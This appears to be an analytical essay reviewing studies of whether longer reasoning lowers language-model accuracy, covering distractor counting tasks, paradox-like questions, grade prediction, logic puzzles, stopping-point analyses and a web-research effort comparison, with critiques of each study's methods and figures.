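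Irrelevant information doesn't always have this effect. The researchers also tested models on GSM-IC, a set of school arithmetic problems with irrelevant material added, and accuracy stayed high as the models reasoned for longer. One possible reason is that GSM-IC problems require a real calculation, so longer reasoning can still be useful. In the fruit question, the real task takes one step, and if the model continues, whether or not it is required to, only the distractors are left to work on. If this is right, the harm depends on how much the model reasons beyond what the question needs, and a later model could avoid it just by stopping sooner, as o3 may already do to some extent.

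The researchers suggest that larger models may be more prone to this kind of distraction, because R1 suffered more than the two 32-billion-parameter models. If so, that would count against the view that inverse scaling is transient. But the comparison is weak evidence, because the models come from two developers with different training methods and the R1 tested was compressed.

### Trivial questions that look like famous paradoxes

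Models also seemed to misjudge how hard a question was because of its framing. To test this, Gema and colleagues wrote trivial questions that resemble well-known puzzles. One borrows from the birthday paradox. In a group of 23 people, there is about a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday. The researchers described a room of people, gave the 50.7% figure and asked how many rooms there were, to which the answer is 1. Google DeepMind had used a similar question on a recruitment page to catch applicants who relied on a language model.

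This set has 812 questions: 92 with no added distractors, and 180 each with one, three, five and seven. Opus 4 and R1 again became less accurate as they reasoned longer. Their answers often began with a comparison to the birthday paradox or another famous puzzle, then applied the elaborate solution that the real puzzle requires.

Adding distractors tended to raise accuracy, the opposite of its effect in the ordinary counting task. The rise was largest for o3 when the researchers controlled its effort. The researchers think o3 recognises the birthday paradox when it appears alone in the prompt and applies a memorised solution. They think adding seven other puzzles makes the paradox harder to recognise, so o3 answers the question at the end instead.

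This explanation is plausible but not fully established. The researchers could read how Opus 4 and R1 reasoned, but OpenAI doesn't show o3's full reasoning, so they had to infer the cause from o3's scores. A prompt crowded with puzzles might also help because no single puzzle stands out as the thing to solve, which could lead any careful reader to focus on the final sentence. One could separate the two explanations by surrounding the paradox with text that poses no puzzle, or by rewording the paradox to make it hard to recognise, without adding any text around it.

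o3's weakness on these questions also isn't inverse scaling in any clear sense. When it chose its own length, its accuracy stayed roughly level from its shortest answers to its longest. It made mistakes because it recognised the framing, and it did so without needing a long chain of reasoning. In this respect the paradox questions resemble the prize tasks Memo Trap and Redefine, where memory also competes with the prompt. A later model could lose its negative effort difference on these questions and go on failing them at every level of effort.

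### Predicting students' grades

The second task uses a public dataset about students' lifestyles. A model sees facts such as how long a student studies and sleeps each day and how stressed the student is, and it predicts the student's grade on a scale from 0 to 10. Gema and colleagues picked 500 students and asked about each of them in three ways, with no examples, with eight examples of other students and their grades, and with sixteen. They measured the error as

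RMSE = √( average of (predicted grade − actual grade)² )

where RMSE stands for root mean square error. Squaring makes one large mistake count for more than several small ones. A trend had to exceed 0.05 on this measure to count as positive or inverse, and the charts for the Claude models cover errors of roughly 0.5 to 0.9.

Study hours are by far the best predictor of grades in this dataset. Their correlation with grades is 0.73, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Study hours alone therefore account for about 53% of the variation in grades (0.73 squared). Most of the other facts have little or no connection with grades.

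Without examples or reasoning, Opus 4's predictions followed study hours closely and gave only slightly too much weight to other factors. As it reasoned for longer, its predictions followed study hours less and sleep, physical activity and stress more, and its error grew as a result. The researchers conclude that extended reasoning shifted it away from a sensible first assumption and toward features that sound plausible but predict little.

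It's debatable whether that counts as bad judgment. Sleep and stress could well affect grades, and without examples the model has no information about how much they do in this dataset. A thoughtful teacher might also decide to give them some weight. But the same model predicted grades better without reasoning, so reasoning made its predictions less accurate. It seems to have adjusted the grade for every feature it could plausibly link to grades. Correlations between predictions and features are also only indirect evidence of what the model relied on. If the students who study most also sleep least, for instance, predictions based on study time will also correlate with sleep.

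Results for the other models varied. When the researchers asked for more reasoning without giving examples, Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini clearly got worse, as Opus 4 did, while Qwen3-32B improved. When the models chose how long to reason, most trends were flat or noisy, and only Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini showed clear inverse scaling. The harm was therefore less widespread than in the counting task.

R1's error also grew, but its results on this task need particular caution because in several cases it gave the student's identification number instead of a grade. The researchers capped these errors at 1,000. Each model gave 1,500 answers per budget without examples, so a single error of 1,000 would raise the average error by about 0.67, more than the whole range of the Claude charts. A few such errors could therefore worsen R1's curve more than misjudging the effect of sleep on grades would.

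### Whether worked examples supply knowledge or avoid a habit

Giving the models examples of other students lowered the error for all of them and removed the inverse scaling in nearly all. With sixteen examples, Opus 4's predictions closely tracked study hours at every reasoning budget. Gema and colleagues found one exception, o3-mini, which still got worse with longer reasoning.

Without reasoning, Opus 4 already weighted the features roughly correctly, but it moved away from those weights as it reasoned. Missing knowledge doesn't easily explain this. At most, its initial assumption was too weak to last once it considered other possibilities. This counts against the most hopeful reading, that the models only lacked information about how much each feature mattered and the examples supplied it. If that were the whole problem, later models could lose the weakness by learning more about the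 world, or users could remove it at once by supplying a few past cases.

However, the models used the examples to find the students most similar to the one in question, and based the prediction on those students' grades. This is a different task from deciding which features matter. It is close to a mechanical procedure, which a longer chain of reasoning can carry out more carefully. A habit of attending to everything also helps, because the procedure compares students on all their features at once. The models could therefore still have this habit, but it would do no harm while they had similar cases to look up.

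Telling the model that study hours predict grades well and the other features predict little, without giving examples, could help to decide between these readings. If longer reasoning then did no harm, missing information had caused the earlier harm. If the predictions still drifted towards sleep and stress, the habit would be the better explanation. A second condition might give only examples of students very unlike the one being assessed, which would make matching difficult but still show which features matter.

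The grades task is useful to the wider dispute because adding examples replaces much of the judgment it requires with a procedure, while the students and the scoring stay the same. Inverse scaling appeared mostly without the examples, as the mismatch view would predict. But the examples also added information, which is enough to explain the result by itself, so the result is weaker evidence for the mismatch view than it would otherwise be.

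Many people who want predictions have past cases to show a model, such as a lender's old loans or a school's students from last year. For them the remedy already works, apart from the trouble with o3-mini. It is less useful for decisions without a close precedent, where people are perhaps most likely to ask for a lot of reasoning.

### Older and newer models in the same family

The nine models include a few pairs of predecessor and successor. Anthropic released Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025 and Sonnet 4 in May. OpenAI released o3-mini in January and o3 in April. The table shows how longer reasoning affected each of them, as Gema and colleagues describe it.

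| Task and design | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4 | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, numbers, length requested | Worse, even with one distractor | Worse, only with several | Nearly perfect throughout | Nearly perfect throughout |
| Counting, numbers, length chosen by the model | Worse | Worse | Nearly perfect throughout | Slightly worse |
| Counting, code, length requested | Worse | Worse | Better | Better |
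| Counting, code, length chosen by the model | Noisy | Worse | Little change | Better, then worse, with several distractors |
| Grades without examples, length requested | Worse | Noisy or worse | Worse | Noisy, slightly worse |
| Grades with examples, length requested | No harm | No harm | Worse | No harm |

With a single numerical distractor, Sonnet 3.7 became less accurate as it reasoned for longer, while its successor, Sonnet 4, did so only with several. But on the code version, when the models chose how long to reason, only Sonnet 4 showed a clear decline. Sonnet 3.7 was already less accurate there in its short answers, so its accuracy had less room to fall.

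The researchers describe Sonnet 4's trend on the grades task as noisy in the main text but inverse in an appendix. Presumably its error grew, but not by enough to separate the confidence intervals. Either way, the trend was less clear than Sonnet 3.7's.

o3 looks like a real improvement over o3-mini on the grades task. The harm from longer reasoning became small and uncertain without examples and disappeared with them. However, o3-mini was OpenAI's small model and o3 its large one, so the improvement could come from model size as well as the new generation. o4-mini, released the same day as o3, is a fairer successor to o3-mini. It did better than o3-mini on grades, and longer reasoning made little difference to its results there. But on the numerical counting questions, when it chose its own reasoning length, it got worse with several distractors, while o3-mini had not. The loss was small,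 and its accuracy stayed above 92%.

The newer models thus showed less harm mainly on the grades task, while on the counting task some harm persisted or even appeared for the first time. Under the mismatch view, we would expect the reverse, since a program can check a count of fruit and the grades task needs judgment. This slightly favors the transient view. However, Opus 4 came out on the same day as Sonnet 4 and showed clear harm on both tasks, so being newer was not enough to prevent it. The models in each pair were also released only about three months apart, which is too short to reveal much about successive generations.

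### Evidence from later models

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the counting or grades tasks on later models. A rerun would be cheap, but it shouldn't use the original counting questions. The dataset is public and the answer is always "2", so a model that has seen a few of the prompts could learn to give that reply. Gema and colleagues included an identifying string that lets developers filter the data out of their training sets, but developers may not use it, and it doesn't remove articles that describe the questions. A new version would need different numbers of objects and a new type of distractor.

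The closest thing to a follow-up, *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026), tests other tasks and models that are hardly newer. It adds distractors to eleven existing datasets, whose tasks include mathematics, science questions, document search and customer service. The distractors are random documents, random chat histories, or invented passages that resemble the question but don't help to answer it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 77.8 on the clean versions, 70.8 with random documents and 48.0 with the invented passages. Stronger models did not reliably resist distractors better, since Gemini 2.5 Pro lost a larger share of its score to the invented passages than OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which started from a lower score.

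Those figures measure the harm from distractors without controlling for answer length. To measure the effect of length, Lee and colleagues borrowed the method of ranking five answers to the same question and found that, with distractors present, longer answers were less accurate. This result extends the pattern from toy questions to standard benchmarks, but it has the same weakness as R1's drop from 70% to 30%.

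Some models' scores fell less on mathematics than on most other tasks. With the lookalike passages, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell only from 87.7 to 83.2 on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, but from 70.2 to 35.2 on a mixed set of hard reasoning problems. gpt-oss-120b fell from 93.0 to 90.0 on AIME and from 53.0 to 33.6 on the mixed set. An updated R1, however, fell from 76.0 to 41.4 on AIME even though it had trained heavily on mathematics. This weakens the case that the smaller falls support the mismatch view, which might attribute them to models' heavy training on contest mathematics.

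Lee and colleagues also tested the role of rewards more directly by trying to remove the weakness through training. They gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning on questions with distractors. Rewarding only correct answers raised its average with lookalike passages from 24.6 to 31.5, and also rewarding it for picking out the helpful information in its reasoning raised the average to 33.4. With random documents, the reward for correct answers raised the average from 35.7 to 38.1, and the additional reward reportedly raised it to 55.5. The 55.5 appears to be a mistake, because the average is a harmonic mean and the eleven scores in that row give about 44.7.

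When the training data included lookalike passages, the ordinary reward achieved most of the gain, though the extra reward still helped. Training with a reward that checks only the final answer can thus build some resistance to distractors, as long as the training questions contain them. Part of the mismatch may come from training on clean prompts rather than from the reward. If so, developers could reduce the harm without a new way to score judgment. However, the experiment measured accuracy in general, not whether longer reasoning became less harmful.

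*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) is a small test of common sense, run on models of 2026, with 100 short questions that people find easy, in 20 categories of five. One asks whether to walk or sail to a dock 100 metres away to have a boat repaired. The answer is to sail, because the boat has to be there. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 answered 77.3% correctly without extended thinking and 80.3% with it, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 went from 70.7% to 74.0%. Another language model judged the answers.

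Thinking lowered Opus 4.6's score by 20 points in one category, where the answer depends on the exact scope of a word, such as "exactly" rather than "at least". Tang calls this an overthinking paradox and suggests that the model's first intuition was right and that further reasoning led it to a wrong answer. The evidence for this is very weak. Although the paper mentions ten runs per question, it reports 300 answers per model to 100 questions, or three runs per question. The category then has 15 answers, and Opus 4.6 went from 9 correct to 6. A single question that it got right three times without thinking and wrong three times with thinking would produce the whole drop.

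Chance could easily produce a drop this large. Even if the 15 answers were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 18 points, and with 20 categories and two models we would expect a few drops of this size. GPT-5.4 gained 13.3 points from thinking in the category where Opus 4.6 lost 20, but lost 26.7 points on questions about everyday physics, where thinking did not change Opus 4.6's score.

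The overall gains are not reliable either. Opus 4.6's three-point gain is nine more correct answers out of 300. Tang also translated the questions into Chinese, mainly to see whether the failures were specific to English. In Chinese, thinking lowered Opus 4.6's score from 83.3% to 80.0% and GPT-5.4's from 70.7% to 65.7%. Averaged over the two languages, thinking made almost no difference to Opus 4.6 and lowered GPT-5.4's score by a little under one point.

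One BrainBench category resembles the fruit questions because it buries a very simple answer in irrelevant detail. The eight models averaged 70% on it, so it was not yet trivial for all of them. Tang lists the effect of thinking for twelve categories, but not for this one. For Opus 4.6, the changes in those twelve add up to its entire overall gain, so any gains and losses in the other eight cancelled out.

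## Logic puzzles and whether length causes the errors

Counting fruit takes only one step, so Gema and colleagues also used logic puzzles to see whether longer reasoning could do harm on tasks that need many steps. A zebra puzzle gives clues about a group of people and their properties, such as their jobs and their positions in a row. The solver works out who has which property, filling in a grid much as in Sudoku, and then answers a question such as which position the designer is in.

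The researchers took 200 of these puzzles from the BIG-Bench Extra Hard benchmark, with grids from 5×5 to 8×8. They estimated that each cell takes one deduction of about 100 tokens, so a solution without backtracking takes about 2,500 tokens on the smallest grid and 6,400 on the largest. The models had up to 16,000 reasoning tokens, which left room for backtracking. All but the 8×8 puzzles included distracting clues, which would have made the 8×8 prompts too long.

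### Chosen lengths and assigned lengths

When the models chose how long to reason, each model's longer answers to a puzzle were less accurate than its shorter ones. Of the three models that the researchers discuss in detail, DeepSeek's R1 lost the most accuracy.

When the researchers assigned the budgets, the results were mixed. Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini improved overall with more reasoning, though Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and then rose again. The summary table lists the trend as noisy for o3, o4-mini and the three open-weight models, although the text describes R1's decline as pronounced at every grid size. o3 improved clearly only on the 8×8 grids, the one size without distracting clues. The clues may have hurt accuracy on the smaller grids, but larger grids also need more steps, which could also explain the difference.

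Gema and colleagues compared the shortest and longest chains of reasoning. In the shortest, the model worked through the clues systematically. In the longest, it tested one hypothesis after another, especially when trying to resolve a contradiction, and often returned to question deductions it had already made. The researchers suggest that an explicit budget may limit this unfocused reasoning, which would explain why the harm was weaker when they assigned the length. But the pattern could also come from ranking answers by their length.

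### Confusion as a common cause

The LessWrong commenter's objection, that confusion may cause both the length and the errors, fits the long Zebra chains well. A model that makes a bad deduction early will run into contradictions later, and trying to resolve them takes many tokens.

The objection applies to the design that ranks five answers by length, but not to the assigned budgets. The commenter directed it at the budgets because answers under the same budget vary in length. But Gema and colleagues averaged over all the answers at each budget, so a confused attempt lowers the average by the same amount whether it is long or short. If a larger budget makes confusion more frequent, the average falls, but in that case the larger budget has done harm.

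Two invented models show the difference between length causing errors and only being correlated with them. One in five of the first model's attempts is confused. Those attempts take 3,000 tokens and are right 45% of the time, while the clear ones take 1,000 tokens and are right 95% of the time. Doubling the budget doubles the length of every attempt and changes nothing else. The second model's attempts are never confused and are all about the same length at a given budget. They are right 85% of the time, but doubling the budget lowers that to 75%.

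| Invented figures | Shortest of five answers | Longest of five answers | Average, normal budget | Average, double budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length harmless, some confusion | 95% | 61% | 85% | 85% |
| Length harmful, no confusion | 85% | 85% | 85% | 75% |

Ranking the first model's answers by length produces a gap of 34 points, even though length does not harm its accuracy. The chance that at least one of five attempts is confused is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, and the longest attempt will then be a confused one. With twenty attempts, that chance rises to 99% and the longest answer is right only 46% of the time, so the gap also depends on how many answers the researcher draws. For the second model, length does harm accuracy, but the harm appears only when the researcher assigns budgets, not when they rank answers.

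This matters for whether the harm will last, because better models should get confused less often on any fixed set of puzzles. If the first model got confused on one attempt in fifty, its gap would shrink from 34 points to about 5, though length would still have no effect on its accuracy. Someone who tracked only ranked answers over several generations could therefore conclude that a harm had passed when none had existed. The gap would also return on a harder set of puzzles. A harm that length itself causes need not shrink as confusion becomes rarer, so the most useful evidence about later models comes from assigned budgets. By that standard, the Zebra results are weak evidence of harm, much weaker than the Claude models' losses on the counting questions.

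### Shortest and longest answers to the same question

Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), at Meta and the Hebrew University, report some of the largest accuracy gaps between short and long answers in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*. They drew 20 answers per question from four open-weight models. The table shows how average accuracy on three 30-problem mathematics contests depends on which of the 20 answers is counted.

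| Model | Longest | Random | Shortest | Shortest minus longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron 49B | 28.9% | 47.7% | 63.4% | 34.5 points |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37.8% | 55.5% | 60.0% | 22.2 points |
| QwQ-32B | 56.7% | 68.9% | 71.1% | 14.4 points |
| DeepSeek R1 (updated version) | 58.9% | 78.2% | 83.3% | 24.4 points |

These gaps are only correlations, because Hassid and colleagues did not change the length of any answer. They also found that harder questions still needed longer reasoning. They left out chains that hit the token limit, so unfinished answers don't explain the gaps. For all four models, the longest answer's accuracy is further below a random answer's than the shortest answer's is above it. A minority of attempts that go badly wrong would produce this pattern, as in the invented example, but so would reasoning length that harms accuracy only when it is very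 long.

Hassid and colleagues propose running several attempts at once and voting among the first to finish. This saves computation and often raises accuracy, but it doesn't show that length causes the errors, because discarding long answers would also work if length were only a symptom of trouble. Hassid and colleagues also trained two models on the shortest chains for each question, which improved their accuracy, while training on the longest brought no significant gain. This doesn't establish the cause either, since the short chains may simply have been better examples to learn from.

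*Re²* (2026) provides more direct evidence of confusion. It drew 128 answers per problem and again found the longer ones less accurate. The researchers read answers of different lengths and concluded that the long ones typically began with a serious mistake, such as choosing the wrong approach, from which the model was unlikely to recover. They also had a model continue from partial chains of reasoning, and its accuracy fell further below that of a fresh attempt as the partial chains got longer. On this account, the early mistake makes the answer long.

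The type of reasoning matters too. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) measured the share of a chain's steps that belonged to attempts the model later abandoned on very hard mathematics problems. As that share grew, accuracy fell roughly in proportion. But Claude 3.7 was more accurate when it used more of the chain to review earlier work. Abandoned attempts and review both lengthen a chain, so length alone is a poor guide to which of them a model tends to produce.

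*Oolong* (2025), a test of gathering information from very long texts, shows that the two kinds of comparison can give different results. For inputs of the same length, longer reasoning chains were less often correct, which the researchers think may be partly because harder problems lead to longer chains. When they varied the reasoning effort of OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, higher effort helped on short inputs but made little difference beyond 64,000 tokens. At 256,000 tokens, the model scored slightly lower with high effort than with low effort.

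If the correlation comes mostly from confusion, it should be strongest on questions that a model gets right only some of the time. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found this pattern. Accuracy was high at nearly every length on easy questions and low at every length on the hardest ones. On questions that the model could sometimes solve, accuracy peaked near or slightly below the average length of the correct answers, and was lower for both shorter and longer answers. The lower accuracy of unusually short answers suggests that some of the length was necessary, as theories of an optimal length predict.

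### Longer answers that follow the same plan

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, tested the confusion objection more directly. They sampled each of 25 models many times on the same questions and looked for pairs of answers that followed the same plan but differed in length by a factor of at least 1.5. A language model judged whether the plans matched, with the numbers hidden. If long answers are worse only because they come from attempts that went off course, the longer answers in these pairs should be as accurate as the shorter ones.

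On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the correlation between length and accuracy for Qwen3-4B was −0.252 across all its answers but about zero within pairs of longer and shorter answers. For 13 reasoning models pooled together, the longer answer was 0.5 points less accurate (confidence interval 0.0 to 1.0 points less). When Claude Opus 4.8 judged the plans instead, the loss was 0.7 points. Models distilled from R1 (smaller models trained to imitate its reasoning) did 1.9 points better with the longer answer. Where length helped, the extra text tended to contain checks of earlier work. Text that only restated or elaborated made no difference.

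This is good evidence that wordiness alone does little harm. However, comparing only answers with the same plan excludes one way longer reasoning could cause errors. A model that has been told or has learned to keep reasoning may abandon a sound plan, and its answer would then never be paired with a short one that kept to that plan. Gema and colleagues saw something like this in the longest Zebra chains, where models second-guessed their deductions. MATH-500 also has no built-in distractors, so Wang and Reid's result is weak evidence about the fruit questions. Repeating their comparison on those questions would show whether using the distractor counts as a change of plan or happens within one.

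### Stopping a chain before its end

Another way to control for confusion is to cut one chain of reasoning at several points and make the model answer at each. Everything before a cut stays the same, including any early mistake, so any later change in accuracy must come from the reasoning after it. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) did this in *Thinking Past the Answer* with five models that reason about images. After every line of reasoning, they added a sentence claiming that the answer had suddenly become clear, which made the model commit to one.

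The researchers then compared the model's final accuracy with what it would have scored if it had stopped at its first correct answer. The gain was nearly 10 points on average, and they put the largest at 21%. It was even larger for two models working with text alone. Qwen3's score would have risen from 55.8% to 77.9% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and from 58.3% to 91.7% on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME. A language model classified the errors that had replaced correct answers to the image questions. Faulty logic and misread images were far more common than miscalculation.

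These gains overstate the harm from extra reasoning, because picking the best stopping point requires already knowing the right answer. Suppose that a model stopped halfway through a chain is equally likely to give the right answer or a wrong one, and that the full chain is equally likely to end on either. Accuracy is 50% at both points, so the extra reasoning makes no difference on average. But if a researcher looks back and picks the best stopping point for each chain, the chains that end on the right answer score 100% and the others, stopped halfway, score 50%. The average is 75%, so the extra reasoning appears to have lowered accuracy by 25 points.

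Stopping at the first correct answer can never score worse than finishing, because any chain that ends correctly still counts as correct, but it also gives full credit for a lucky guess. Caldarella and colleagues argue that guessing is not the explanation, because models lost correct answers more often on open questions (24% of solved questions) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), where guessing is easier. This is reasonable evidence against guessing, but a model that wavers between two plausible answers would still produce the effect.

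In their own results, stopping early without this knowledge reduced accuracy. Stopping each chain once its answer had stayed the same for five steps lowered average accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%, and stopping after two unchanged steps lowered it to 63.2%. The models did sometimes abandon right answers, but letting them finish corrected more answers than it spoiled, at least compared with these two rules.

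### How much of the loss is hindsight

A larger study makes it possible to estimate the size of the effect. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, collected 16 chains for each of 963 questions from six open-weight models. The questions covered contest mathematics, MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and programming. They cut the chains about every 256 tokens and drew 16 answers at each cut. For each chain, they calculated

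loss = max P(*k*) − P(*n*)

where P(*k*) is the share of correct answers at cut *k* and *n* is the end of the chain. The average loss ranged from 5.6 to 13.4 points depending on the model, with a mean of 9.0.

The end of the chain is one of the cuts, so the loss can't be negative, and chance alone makes it positive. If a model's true accuracy were 50% at every one of 30 cuts, the best of the 30 measurements would typically come out at about 75%, because 16 answers per cut give only a rough estimate. Guan and colleagues found that the average loss would have been 11.1 points with 4 answers per cut and 9.9 with 8. More than 16 would presumably lower it further, but no number of answers would remove the advantage of picking the best cut afterwards.

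The researchers also calculated the highest accuracy that different kinds of stopping rule could reach if whoever applied them knew the results in advance.

| Rule | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reasoning | 36.3% |
| Always reason to the end | 72.3% |
| For each question, choose full reasoning or none | about 73% |
| For each question, choose one token limit for all 16 chains | about 76% |
| For each chain, choose its own stopping point | about 81% |

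Reasoning to the end is twice as accurate as not reasoning at all. Setting the ideal token limit for each question would add less than 4 points. The other 5 points come from treating chains for the same question differently, which benefits most from hindsight. Even the smaller gain is probably an overestimate, because setting the limits also requires knowing which answers were right. Length therefore probably lowers accuracy on these tests by a few points at most.

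One result in the study doesn't depend on picking the best point. Most late stretches of reasoning left accuracy unchanged, but in some of the later intervals, more stretches lowered it than raised it. This may be a real harm, but its size is hard to know because the comparison counts the changes without their sizes and only the longest chains reach those intervals.

Forcing a model to keep reasoning avoids the hindsight problem. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) added the word "Wait" whenever a model tried to finish early. They report that R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's accuracy on 60 AIME problems peaked at 55.8% with 12,000 tokens and fell to 54.9% with 16,000. But they describe using one answer per problem, so accuracy could only change in steps of 1.7 points, and the reported drop is 0.9. They also count more changes from right to wrong between 12,000 and 16,000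 tokens (79) than between 8,000 and 16,000 (61), which is impossible because the first range lies within the second. The decline may be real, but these figures can't establish it.

### Equal token limits

Longer reasoning can also look harmful when the model hasn't finished. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b at three effort levels on GPQA Diamond and on 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. They cut off high-effort runs at the number of tokens a low- or medium-effort run had needed to finish the same question, then took the high-effort run's answer. The lower-effort runs were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate than the truncated high-effort runs.

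The researchers found a simpler explanation for this result than high effort making each token of reasoning worse. At a fixed limit of 512 tokens, most of the lower-effort run's advantage came from questions that it had finished and the high-effort run had not. Where both were still reasoning, the differences were small, went in both directions and could have been chance. High effort could also end up more accurate if it had time to finish. A test with a tight token limit can therefore show lower accuracy at high effort even when extra reasoning would eventually help.

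The finished lower-effort answers were more often right at that point than the interrupted high-effort runs, but when they were wrong they tended to be very confident. Between 21% and 36% of the finished lower-effort answers gave the correct option a probability below 1 in 10,000, compared with at most 12% of the interrupted high-effort runs.

Carlon and colleagues also cut Qwen3-14B's chains at fixed points, regardless of the answers. On MMLU-Pro, its accuracy rose from 50.4% with no reasoning to 60.0% at 512 tokens, 70.8% at 2,048 and 76.6% at 8,192. In another test, on chains that had reached a wrong answer, answering at once corrected 20% to 30% of them, and a long continuation corrected 27% to 38%. Studies that stop at the first correct answer never lose these late corrections. Still, 36% to 56% of the continued chains kept their original wrong answer, so further reasoning often fails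 to fix a mistake even when it does no more damage.

Asking a model to be brief sometimes changed how it reasoned. When Qwen3-14B was asked to reason concisely and give a usable answer early, its accuracy at 512 tokens rose from 59.7% to 63.5%. Part of the gain came from finishing sooner, but accuracy was also 2.7 points higher on questions where neither run had finished. By 2,048 tokens, the overall gain had shrunk to 1 point and was uncertain.

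### Older and newer models

The six models that Guan and colleagues tested form two groups by release date, although none of these studies set out to compare generations. Three are distilled versions of R1 from January 2025. The other three, two Qwen3 models and gpt-oss-20b, came out in July and August 2025. The table gives simple averages of the models' results for each group.

| Test | Loss, older three | Loss, newer three | Final accuracy, older three | Final accuracy, newer three |
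|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (mathematics) | 7.4 points | 2.4 points | 55.7% | 78.7% |
| MATH-500 | 2.1 points | 1.5 points | 94.1% | 95.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 20.3 points | 13.7 points | 58.0% | 68.4% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 12.6 points | 12.3 points | 55.0% | 69.3% |

The newer models lost less on every test, as we would expect if inverse scaling is transient. But they were also more accurate, and a model that is nearly always right can't have abandoned many correct answers, nor can chance raise its best score far above its average. Within each family, the more accurate model also had the smaller average loss. The fairest comparison is between the distilled 32-billion-parameter model and Qwen3-4B, whose average accuracies were close, at 71.1% and 74.0%. Their losses were 8.9 and 9.1 points. Qwen3-4B, the newer of the two, reached similar accuracy with an eighth of the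 parameters, but it was no better at keeping its correct answers.

The pattern across tests doesn't clearly favor the mismatch view either. The loss shrank by the most points on the science questions, but by the largest proportion, about two thirds, on contest mathematics, a standard subject for verifiable rewards. It hardly shrank on programming, even though a program can check answers there just as easily. Most of the programming result comes from Qwen3-4B, which lost 18.3 points there, more than any of the older models. The two groups of models also learned to reason in different ways, since the distilled models imitated R1's reasoning chains instead of being trained with rewards.

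Training a model to decide when to reason might make it abandon fewer correct answers without improving its reasoning. Caldarella and colleagues compared VL-Rethinker, whose training encourages it to think more, with DualMind-VLM, which learns to choose whether to reason. The two were almost equally accurate, but DualMind-VLM's chains were less than half as long. It abandoned a correct answer on 8.6% of questions, compared with 11.1% for VL-Rethinker. Its shorter chains gave it fewer chances to change its answer, so the lower figure doesn't show that it was better at judging its answers.

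## Web research at low and high effort in successive models

In February 2026 FutureSearch, a company that sells AI research agents, published what may be the most direct comparison of effort levels in successive models. It ran five models at low and high effort on its own Deep Research Bench, a set of more than 150 web research tasks such as finding a dataset, checking a claim or extracting a number. According to FutureSearch's *A guide for LLM assisted web research*, the tasks are difficult and run on frozen snapshots of the internet, so changes to the live web shouldn't affect the scores. The tasks fall between arithmetic and judgment, because many have an answer that someone can look up, but the model has to decide which sources to trust and when it has found enough.

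### The scores

*Higher effort settings in LLMs can reduce accuracy* (Mühlbacher, February 12, 2026) reported results for four models. Mühlbacher's follow-up six days later, *More reasoning tokens helps Claude, but not GPT or Gemini*, added Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Model | Low effort | High effort | Effort difference | Cost per task, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.9% | 54.8% | −0.1 points | $0.31 to $0.46 |
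| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.1% | 55.0% | +1.9 points | $0.24 to $0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.4% | 54.9% | +4.5 points | $0.27 to $0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 49.6% | 48.1% | −1.5 points | $0.25 to $0.39 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.9% | 47.9% | −2.0 points | $0.05 to $0.14 |

Mühlbacher concludes that more effort hurts GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, makes no difference to Opus 4.5 and helps only the two Claude 4.6 models. He thinks most models waste the extra reasoning on second-guessing good early findings, chasing marginal sources and over-qualifying simple answers, because the hard part of web research is finding information rather than reasoning about it. This explanation resembles the mismatch view, but he doesn't report how often the models did these things.

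He also calls GPT-5's loss a "3-point accuracy penalty", although his table shows 1.5 points. He may have meant a relative loss, since 1.5 is about 3% of 49.6.

### Whether the 4.6 generation learned to use effort

Mühlbacher suggests that something in the 4.6 generation improved how models use additional reasoning in web research. If he is right, this fits the prediction that inverse scaling will prove transient.

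The scores give little support to this reading. The difference between the high-effort and low-effort scores rose by 2.0 points from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, but 1.8 of those points came from a lower score at low effort and only 0.2 from a higher score at high effort. At high effort, Opus 4.6 scored about the same as Opus 4.5 did at either level, and it cost $0.55 per task, compared with $0.31 for Opus 4.5 at low effort.

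Sonnet 4.6 gained the most, but the table contains no earlier Sonnet, so its gain can't show a change between generations. At high effort, all three Claude models scored between 54.8% and 55.0%. This could be a coincidence, or something other than reasoning, such as the search tools or tasks with disputed answers, could be limiting these models to about 55%. If there is such a limit, the difference between each model's high-effort and low-effort scores would depend almost entirely on its low-effort score.

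The difference between results at high and low effort can therefore improve even if long reasoning does not, which is a fifth way a harm can disappear from a chart. The gain may also not be general, since thinking made almost no difference to Opus 4.6's results on BrainBench.

### What "low effort" meant

The effort setting also worked differently in the two Opus models. According to Anthropic, programmers using Opus 4.5 set an effort level and a separate budget of thinking tokens. On Opus 4.6, the recommended method is adaptive thinking, in which the model decides when and how much to think, guided by the effort level. Mühlbacher doesn't state what thinking budget he gave Opus 4.5. If it was the same at both effort levels, raising the effort may have increased reasoning less in Opus 4.5 than in Opus 4.6.

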